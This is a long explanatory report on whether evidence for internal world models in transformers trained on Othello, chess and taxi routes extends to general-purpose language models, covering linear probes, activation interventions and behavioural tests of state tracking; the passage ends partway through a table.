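# Do findings about world models in toy games extend to general-purpose language models?

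## What is a world model, and how does a closed game differ from ordinary text?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training on a large amount of text adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions are good, and nobody enters facts about the world by hand. Researchers have long disagreed about what those numbers represent. Some think they store statistical associations between words, while others think they also give rise to a world model, which is an internal record of the situation the text is about.

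Much of the evidence for the second view comes from board games. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of Othello moves, then recovered the board position from the network's internal numbers. People now cite that result well beyond Othello. Dubois (2026), in the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, calls the network "the cleanest demonstration" that language models build such records. But the network never processed any English, whereas a general-purpose language model is trained mainly on broad text and code and used for many tasks. Whether findings about the network also hold for such a model depends partly on what Othello has that ordinary text lacks.

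### Two moves of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of eight columns (a to h, from the left) and eight rows (1 to 8, from the top). Each disc has a black side and a white side. At the start, White has discs on d4 and e5, and Black has discs on e4 and d5. Each disc a player places must trap an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking, and the outflanked discs flip to the player's colour.

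Black opens with d3. The white disc on d4 is now between black discs on d3 and d5, so it turns black. White replies with c3. The disc on d4 is now between white discs on the diagonal from c3 to e5, so it turns white again. The written record of the game is "d3, c3". The colour of d4 has changed twice, but d4 doesn't appear in the record, and it never can, because the four centre squares are full from the start. The network that Li and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of sixty items, one for each square outside the centre four.

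The colour of the disc on d4 affects which moves Black can legally play next. Because d4 is white, Black may play c4, which traps that disc between c4 and Black's disc on e4. If d4 were black, c4 would flip nothing and be illegal, while b2 and f6, which are illegal in the real position, would be legal. Predicting Black's legal moves reliably therefore means taking account of d4's colour, which must be worked out from the list of moves. The facts that affect what can happen next make up the *state* of a situation.

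### How researchers look inside a network

Language models handle text as *tokens*. In English a token is usually a word or part of one, and in the Othello records it is a single move. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This process repeats over millions of sequences and uses no description of a board.

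A network's *layers* lie between its input and output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer combines information about the current token with information about earlier ones and passes the result to the next layer. At every stage, each token has its own list of numbers, called *activations*. The Othello network has eight layers and 512 activations per token at each stage. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights are fixed once training is over.

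People can't interpret a list of 512 numbers by looking at it, so researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from the activations. To build one for d4, they run many games through the network, record the activations after each move, and use an ordinary Othello program to find the true contents of the square. The probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one each for "black", "white" and "empty", and picks the label with the largest sum. The researchers fit the weights on some of the games and test the probe on the rest. If it does well on the test games, the activations encode the contents of d4 in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

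The probe should be simple because a more powerful one might work out the board itself. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, points out that activations might hold only a compressed copy of the move list, and that a sufficiently powerful classifier could still learn to compute the board from it. The probe's success would then not show that the model had worked out the board.

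Even when a linear probe accurately decodes information from a network, the network may never use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

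An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. In the earlier position, after d3 and c3, a researcher alters the activations just enough to change the probe's output for d4 to black, lets the rest of the computation run, and looks at the predictions. If the network relies on its record of d4, the probability of c4 should fall and those of b2 and f6 should rise. If the predictions stay the same, the probe has probably found information the network doesn't use. This test follows a standard account of causation that Millière and Buckner set out, in which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second.

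### From recovering a state to simulating one

Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. The term has since spread to many systems. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. As a result, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), papers can report strong progress under one reading of the term and still not be comparable under another.

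For language models the weakest useful sense is that someone can recover the state from the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this an exact form. Let w be a situation, α the process that turns it into text, f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, and g a simple function such as a linear probe. Let φ be a function, simple enough for a person to describe, that reduces the situation to the facts of interest. The network contains a world model if

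g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

holds, at least to a good approximation, across situations. In Othello w is a game in progress, α writes down its moves, and φ looks at the board. The equation then says that reading the probe gives the same answer as looking at the board.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions to exclude trivial cases that fit this definition. They count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract the same facts from the raw input, and as *emergent* only if none could extract them from the output. The second condition excludes, for instance, a mood representation inside a program built to rate the mood of a review, because the program's output already gives the mood.

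A stronger sense requires the network to use the state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate it with a 2017 network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When they fixed the unit at one value, the network wrote positive continuations, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative ones. The unit therefore affects the sentiment of the output, though it does not determine which character comes next.

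A still stronger requirement is that the model can simulate, computing the state that would follow from a given state and a possible action. This is what "world model" usually means in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting. Dubois writes it as a transition function T that takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states. An Othello network with this ability could compute the board that c4 would produce before anyone plays it.

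In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell uses an example from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas to compare what each kind of model can do. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell considers a language model's ability to track who does what in a story close to an orrery. In early 2025, she knew of little evidence that language models had anything like the simulator.

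Researchers also disagree about whether to look for a world model in a network's behaviour, its internals or both. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) defines a world model as a set of states together with a rule that assigns each input to one of them, and tests for one by observing how a model adapts to new tasks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object to inferring a world model from performance alone. They argue that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a giant look-up table, and that calling the table a model of the game would not be helpful. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, want evidence from both behaviour and internals. They accept a weak sense of the term, in which the state can be decoded from the network, and reserve a strong sense for models that are also coherent, causally used and able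 to support generalisation to new situations. Two papers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a network "has a world model". Below, "world model" on its own has the weak sense.

### What Othello has that a news story lacks

Othello and chess are *closed games*: their rules are fixed and complete, and the list of moves determines the whole position. Compare an invented news item:

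> The mayor of Port Ansel resigned on Tuesday after auditors found two million pounds missing from the harbour fund. Her deputy, who had defended her in March, will run the council until an election in May.

In the framework that Zhu uses, a system receives observations that may reveal only part of the underlying state, and it has to estimate the rest. The Othello record "d3, c3" leaves nothing to estimate because it is compatible with exactly one position. The news item is compatible with many situations: the mayor may have taken the money, a clerk may have, or it may turn up in another account. Even a perfect reader could not recover the full situation from the news item, so a fair test can cover only what the text establishes.

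The state of an Othello game is also small and always has the same form. Each of the 64 squares has three possible contents, so the whole state takes about 101 bits. Researchers know in advance which facts to look for, and a short program can compute the right answers. The state of Port Ansel has no fixed form. It includes offices, sums of money, dates, loyalties and who knew what, and a report of a football match would need a different set of facts. With text, researchers therefore have to guess which facts a model records as well as how it encodes them, while in Othello they have to guess only the encoding.

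Othello and ordinary text also differ in how often a prediction depends on the state. In Othello nearly every prediction does, because every token is a move whose legality depends on the discs around it. A network without a good substitute for the board would constantly make mistakes. In the news item, a model can predict a day of the week after "resigned on" and a currency after "two million" without knowing who is running the council. Other words do depend on the situation. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas uses an old example in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. The story continues with "He will", and the next words have to fit a Jack who owns a top and may be about to get another. Such words are scattered through ordinary prose, so the pressure to track the state is probably weaker and less consistent there.

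Othello records list the moves but never the position, so if a linear probe finds the colour of d4, the network has very likely computed it from the moves. We can't infer the same about which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board and the move list shows this directly. Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the input is enough to recover it. In the news item, the second sentence all but states who is in charge, so a probe for that fact might be detecting the words "deputy" and "run the council". The problem extends beyond single sentences, because counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of things like geography, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe. A probe that recovers geography from a language model therefore doesn't by itself show that the network's layers computed anything beyond such counts.

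A single system of rules covers every Othello game, but events in Port Ansel depend on election law, accountancy, gossip and the tides, and the next document in the training data may be a recipe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg account for this variety with the idea of a *local* world model, which meets their definition only for some range of situations. They speculate that general-purpose systems can have at most local world models. If they are right, the Othello result would at best extend to large models in some subjects, and researchers would have to establish it for each subject separately.

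The last difference is the supply of data. Li and colleagues collected 140,526 championship games played by people, then had a program generate 20 million more for training by choosing legal moves at random. The program could have generated as many games as they wanted, and random play reaches positions that sensible players avoid. No program generates true reports from town councils. A language model could write endless sequels to the Port Ansel story, but nothing a real council did would constrain them. As van Duijn and colleagues remark, text written by people covers only the parts of the world that people found worth describing.

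These six features do not always occur together. A set of English instructions for moving objects between boxes has a small, exact state, although it is not a game. Poker has fixed rules, but the betting does not reveal the cards. A finding that needs only an exact state might well hold for the box instructions and fail for the mayor example, so it matters which feature the finding depends on.

### Why study toys, and what "transfer" means

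Researchers start with closed games, even though they are unusual, because they can control the experiment. They can train a small network, choose exactly what goes into its training data, check its activations against a known answer, and start again with one thing changed. Large models are harder to study. Interventions require access to a model's weights, and van Duijn and colleagues give this as one reason why evidence from interventions comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks, except where the developers of the largest models study their own. Li and colleagues hoped that ideas and techniques from the simplified setting might eventually be useful for natural language.

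People often ask whether results like these "transfer", which can mean two things. They may be asking whether practice at one task makes a person or a network better at another, or whether something researchers found in one system also holds in a different one. Suppose a chess master takes up bridge and plays no better than any other beginner. Her skill has not transferred. But bridge experts may still remember hands in the way chess experts remember positions, and if they do, a finding about chess players also holds for bridge players.

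Whether a network's skills transfer is a separate question from whether findings about it extend to other models. The Othello network cannot write a sentence, since its whole vocabulary is sixty squares, but this has no bearing on whether a language model stores facts about a story in a form that a linear probe can read. Similarly, if training on chess improved a model's arithmetic, that would be a transfer of skill, but it would not show whether the model represents sums in the way it represents positions. In this report, "skill transfer" refers only to abilities, and a finding *extends* if comparable tests give the same result in a general-purpose language model. Methods need a separate check, because a linear probe might work well on a large model and show that the model keeps no complete record of the situation.

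## What has been found inside transformers trained on game moves?

The Othello experiments grew out of work on chess. Programmers had already trained transformers on lists of chess moves to see how well they would play. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) instead asked whether such a network keeps track of the pieces, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. A network like theirs, trained only on games, is a *game-trained transformer*.

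### Testing a chess network through its predictions

Toshniwal and colleagues wrote each move as two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it reaches. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes "f1b5", and the network treats the two squares as separate tokens. This lets researchers test the network without looking inside it. After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, for example, they can add the token f1 and see which square the network ranks highest as the next token. The piece on f1 is a bishop that can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network ranks g1 highest, it has probably failed to track which kind of piece is on f1, since bishops don't move sideways. If it ranks g2 highest, it has probably failed to track the pawn there.

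The network had 12 layers and was tested on positions 51 to 100 moves into games whose exact openings were not in its training data. When the researchers named the piece that the player had actually moved, the network's top-ranked destination square was legal 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000 and 97.7% after 200,000. When they named a different piece, the network trained on 200,000 games ranked a legal square first 91.9% of the time. The researchers also trained a second version with letters for the type of piece added to some of the moves, so that they could later enter a letter, such as "N" for knight, and check where the network placed that piece. This version gave a correct square at least 99.6% of the time.

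These results are hard to explain unless the network works out a good deal about the position. But they concern only its outputs, one piece at a time, so they don't show whether its activations represent the whole board, or in what form.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues looked for that record in a network trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. The network, Othello-GPT, has 25.3 million weights, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). They trained one copy on four fifths of the championship games and another on the 20 million games of random legal moves. The input doesn't encode the board's geometry, so the network has to learn from the games that c3 is next to c4.

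The researchers then checked how often the network's top prediction broke the rules in games it had not trained on, and how often probes misclassified a square. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives the lowest error across layers for each kind of probe.

| Version of Othello-GPT | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
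| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorisation does not explain the network's legal moves. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues retrained the network without the games that began with one particular move. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the ordinary test games, about a quarter of which began with the missing move.

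Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on an untrained one, whose random weights still pass along some information about which squares players have used. So the researchers tried a slightly more powerful probe, which computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative sums with zero, and takes weighted sums of the results. The error fell to 1.7% on the network trained on random games.

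A more powerful probe might work out the board by itself instead of reading it from the network. But the same nonlinear probe misread a quarter of the squares on activations from an untrained network with random weights, even though those activations also depend on the moves. Its success on the trained network therefore came mostly from something the network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

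### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses this record, Li and colleagues changed it. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, B′. If x stands for the activations, p(x) for the probe's output and L for its error, each small step is

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. They edited the activations for the most recent move, starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at each later one. Editing a single layer would probably not be enough, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.

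The researchers ran 1,000 tests on positions reachable through legal play and 1,000 on unreachable positions, changing one square in each test. They compared the N legal moves on the new board with the network's N highest-ranked moves, counting wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. The unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable positions and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. After the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Because the two lists have the same length, each wrong inclusion comes with a wrong omission, so 0.12 errors amounts to about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

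In the earlier example, turning d4 black after d3 and c3 gives a position that no game can produce. Black must have played d3 first, and White's c3 is legal only because it turns d4 white. A network could not have memorised the right continuation for such a board. If its predictions fit the altered board, its later layers must be computing them at least partly from the record of the discs. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares the experiment to rearranging seeds that a crow has laid out in the pattern of an Othello game, after which the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

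The same technique can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues altered each network's record of one square at a time and measured how far the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, which fits with strong players considering more than legality.

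### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) soon overturned the conclusion that the code was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they studied the version of the same network trained on random games. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe read the board almost perfectly.

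The disc on d4 shows why the labels matter. It starts as "yours" because it is white and Black moves first. The next two moves both change its colour, but they also pass the turn, so it stays "yours" throughout. The new labels also suit the network's task of predicting moves for both sides. For either side, a move is legal if a line of "yours" runs from the empty square to a "mine" at the far end.

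A linear probe can't convert one set of labels into the other. Let s be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". A disc is black when the product sm equals 1 and white when it equals −1. Suppose the activations contain s and m, and a probe computes as + bm + k, aiming for a positive result when the disc is black and a negative one when it is white. The two ways for a disc to be black require

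a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0,

and adding these gives k > 0. The two ways for it to be white require

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0,

which gives k < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, even though the information is complete. A nonlinear probe can combine s and m, which is probably what the probe of Li and colleagues had learned to do.

For a single square, the linear probe of Nanda and colleagues is

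p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where x is the list of activations, W holds the probe's weights, with one row each for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the softmax function turns the three weighted sums into probabilities that add up to one. The accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest stage they tested to 99.6% near the end of the network. A linear probe for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0%, and always choosing the commonest content for each square at that point in a game gave 61.8%.

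A later analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), compares the probes with a linear readout of the move list that reflects where players put discs but ignores flips. With black and white labels, the readout is right about 76% of the time, slightly more often than a linear probe on the activations. With "mine" and "yours" labels, it is right about 80% of the time, while the probe reaches 98.6%. The probe's advantage there comes from flips the network has computed, so the record counts as learned in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

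A linear code also makes interventions much simpler. Each row of W is a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could replace the repeated adjustments with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αw

Here w is the direction for the desired content and α sets the strength of the edit. After d3 and c3, adding the "mine" direction for d4 should make the network predict moves as though Black owned that disc. On 1,000 test positions, unedited predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the altered board. Adding the vector reduced the average to 0.10, about the same as the older method. Erasing a disc left even fewer errors, averaging 0.02. *MetaOthello* (2026) later applied the same kind of edit to networks trained on variants of Othello.

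*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network has copies of the board beyond the one a linear probe finds, by deleting the directions the probe used for each square and then training a new probe on what remained. Accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 33%, no better than picking one of three labels at random. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a copy stored in a more complicated form.

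Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the process that produces the record. In a transformer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first layer, heads pass along which squares players have already used, and after this step a probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, which fits a code of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the average error against the unflipped board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use this information.

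### Chess-GPT and the strength of the players

All this evidence for a linear code came from random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the same methods had given poor results on the Othello network trained on human games. That would be a serious limitation, since people don't choose words at random when they write. Karvonen suspected that the human data set was too small and turned to chess, which has millions of recorded games.

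Adam Karvonen trained two networks, now usually called Chess-GPT, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. They read games in standard notation one character at a time, so a single move spans several tokens. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the lowest level of Stockfish, a strong chess program, with draws counting as half a win. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched the moves of any training game past the tenth turn.

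Karvonen's linear probes sorted each square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either side. He again labelled the sides as the player about to move and the opponent. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network, 99.1% in the smaller one, and about 75% in untrained networks. Empty squares and pieces that rarely move make a fairly high score easy, but they don't explain the difference, because the trained networks also scored higher on every kind of piece. On a measure that penalises both missed pieces and false alarms, each kind scored at least 0.97 out of 1 in the trained networks and below 0.69 in the untrained ones.

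Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on its square, and sampled five new moves. In the larger network, this edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. That increase alone is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because removing a piece mostly takes moves away, so a network that merely stopped moving the missing piece would also score well. But the share of moves that were legal on the *original* board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. At most 8.0% of the moves were illegal on both boards, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving to the vacated square. The network therefore sometimes treated the square as empty. The edit was imprecise, though, because it also made the network's record of nearby pawns less distinct.

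Unlike random Othello games, the chess games had players of different strength, which is measured by Elo ratings that rise with wins and fall with losses. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one. The training records contained no ratings, but weak and strong players tend to make different moves, so estimating a player's strength helps to predict the next character.

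He then computed the average activations for 2,000 games between stronger players and 2,000 between weaker ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector". Subtracting it cut the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while more than 98% of its moves remained legal. Adding it raised the score only to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. This is probably because random moves resemble weak play, so the network then predicts weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill.

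The skill result matters beyond chess because a player's strength is not part of the position, and the list of moves does not determine it. The network had to estimate it from incomplete evidence, as a reader must estimate much of the situation behind the Port Ansel story. But a division of players into strong and weak is far simpler than the situation a news report describes.

Similar probing has succeeded in other models. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) found signs that networks trained on checkers keep a record of the board, though they ran no interventions. Yuan and Søgaard extended the Othello work to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.

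### Networks that receive the board

Some of the best-known interpretability research on chess is about networks that receive the board position as input, so they don't have to infer it from a list of moves. One is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes its input as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, with separate grids for the locations of each side's pawns, knights and other pieces. The stack includes the current position and the seven before it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same design, also takes the board as input. Finding a bishop's position inside either network would therefore show only that the network had retained information from its input.

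Researchers can usefully look in AlphaZero for knowledge that goes beyond the location of the pieces. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for concepts that human players use, such as how safe the king is, how freely the pieces can move, and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They took many of these concepts from the formulas in Stockfish and wrote another 116 themselves. They tested every layer at many points during training and compared the results with those from probes on the raw input and on an untrained network.

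Most of the ideas were hard to read from the input or the untrained network. For many of them, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. One probe for Stockfish's overall score of a position explained more than 75% of the variation in that score. Some ideas about pawns remained almost unreadable throughout. AlphaZero had never trained on a human game, so its matches with human ideas could not have come from copying human play. A later project, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), instead extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

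The AlphaZero results are evidence that a network learns chess concepts, whereas the Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT results are evidence that a network can recover a board state it is never shown. The AlphaZero evidence is also only correlational. McGrath and colleagues explain that it is difficult to intervene on one chess concept without changing others, because facts about pins, checks and captures depend on each other. Intervening is easier in Othello, because changing the colour of one disc leaves the other 63 squares unchanged.

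### When a probe finds information the network ignores

A probe that succeeds on a trained network and fails on both the raw input and an untrained network shows that training made the information easier to extract, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It outputs the second value. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, yet replacing that value with any other number would leave the output unchanged.

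The same thing happens in networks that weren't built to demonstrate it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but altering those parts didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, altering them did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. So a failed probe doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant. A single probe can also rely on both information the model uses and information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the features a probe shares with the model's computation changed the output much more than removing features that only the probe relied on.

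For these reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and then testing these in other ways, such as by intervention. Some philosophers define representation so that an internal feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the behaviour and helps to explain why the behaviour succeeds, a view Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

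Othello-GPT meets this standard better than most networks. An intervention can push the activations so far from their normal range that the network malfunctions, but random damage would be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves of a chosen board. The board record therefore clearly influences the predictions, though this doesn't show how the network computes the record or whether it uses it every time. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares become readable, which suggests that it sometimes finds them without the complete board record.

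## Did these models learn the rules of the game or many local shortcuts?

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing this board representation changes which moves the network predicts. Researchers disagree about how much this proves. Yuan and Søgaard found similar board features in all seven of their models, and consider this strong evidence that such models learn the board. Others suspect that the networks rely on *heuristics*, local rules that give the right answer in many cases without using the full state. A network that relies on heuristics might produce a readable board in ordinary games but go wrong in unusual ones, so testing unusual games could help distinguish the two views.

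### Do equal positions get equal treatment?

A network can make legal moves without any record of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

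A test may have to look many moves ahead to tell two positions apart. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two different states, some continuation (a sequence of further moves) is legal from one and illegal from the other, provided the description of the game has no redundant states. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In these tests, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 0.01.

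The *compression* test uses pairs of records that lead to the same state. In Othello, "d3, c3, c4" and "c4, c3, d3" produce the same board, where White has exactly two legal replies, c5 and e3. A network that tracks the board should therefore accept the same continuations after either record. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one record and check whether it also accepts them after the other. If it rejects any of them, it fails the test for that pair.

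The *distinction* test uses records that lead to different states. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first record but not after the second, and let M₁ and M₂ be the continuations the network accepts after each. Recall is the share of B that the network also treats differently:

recall = |B ∩ (M₁ \ M₂)| / |B|

Conversely, precision takes the shortest continuations that the network accepts only after the first record and measures what share of them are legal only after that record.

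Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT and to three transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
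| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello network trained on random games passes almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games fails. Its compression score of zero probably exaggerates the failure. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so the championship network gives some of those moves probabilities close to the 0.01 threshold. Two game records that lead to the same board can then fail the test because of a small difference in probability. The order of the moves may also reveal something about the players, which would be a good reason to predict different continuations from the same board.

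Another experiment avoids both problems. The researchers let each network play out games but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1% of the moves, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal to the end, and at 10%, only 5% did. At least 96% of the other network's games stayed legal at every replacement rate they tried, even when the replacement was the legal move the network had ranked lowest.

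### The street map inside the taxi network

The taxi records give a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, so a network has to infer which of 4,580 intersections the taxi has reached. All three networks chose a legal turn almost every time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time. When asked for a route between two new points, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. But when two routes had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, this network usually accepted different continuations after one than after the other.

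Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random walks. Their program kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when the network's directions left no other way to continue. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes are not just random errors in an otherwise accurate map.

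These faults matter less in practice than the picture suggests. The random-walk network still completed essentially every route when random legal turns replaced 10% of its choices, and it completed 74% when they replaced 75%. The network trained on shortest routes completed only 8% at the 10% replacement rate.

In both settings, the networks trained on random sequences did best. They also had the most data, but quantity alone doesn't explain their success. The network trained on routes in varying traffic had 31 million examples, more than ten times as many as the network trained on shortest routes, and did no better. Ordinary text is purposeful, like championship play, but far more plentiful and varied, so neither kind of network clearly shows what to expect from a general-purpose language model.

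The same researchers also tested some general-purpose models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. However, when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged a further clue consistent with one set but not the other, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. Much stronger models now exist. The test also examined only written answers, so it can't show what GPT-4 represented internally.

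Passing tests on randomly chosen positions doesn't rule out failures elsewhere. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built opponents that choose legal chess moves to make a network predict an illegal one. These opponents succeeded against every network tested, including those trained on random games, although some choices of data and training made the networks much more resistant.

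### The inductive bias probe

A network might also have a good record of the board and fail to use it when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests for this with an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't read activations. It examines how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. For Othello, the procedure has four steps:

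1. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1. Move lists that produce the same board therefore share a label.
2. They choose 100 labelled examples and fine-tune a copy of the network on them, which means training it a little further.
3. They record the labels the fine-tuned copy predicts for other move lists.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labelled examples, starting from the original network each time, and compare the predictions for pairs of move lists.

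Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m(x) the label the fine-tuned network predicts. The probe then has two measures:

respecting state: R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state: D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R is high if inputs that lead to the same state get the same label, and D is high if inputs that lead to different states often get different labels. Both measures are needed because a network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on R.

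The lists x₁ = "d3, c3, c4" and x₂ = "c4, c3, d3" lead to board A, while x₃ = "e6, f6, f5" and x₄ = "f5, f6, e6" lead to a different board, B. There are four ways to label the two boards. The table shows what three imaginary networks predict for x₁ to x₄, in order, after fine-tuning on only x₁ and x₃.

| Labels of A and B | Uses the board | Groups x₂ with x₃ and x₄ | Copies x₁'s label to everything |
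|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
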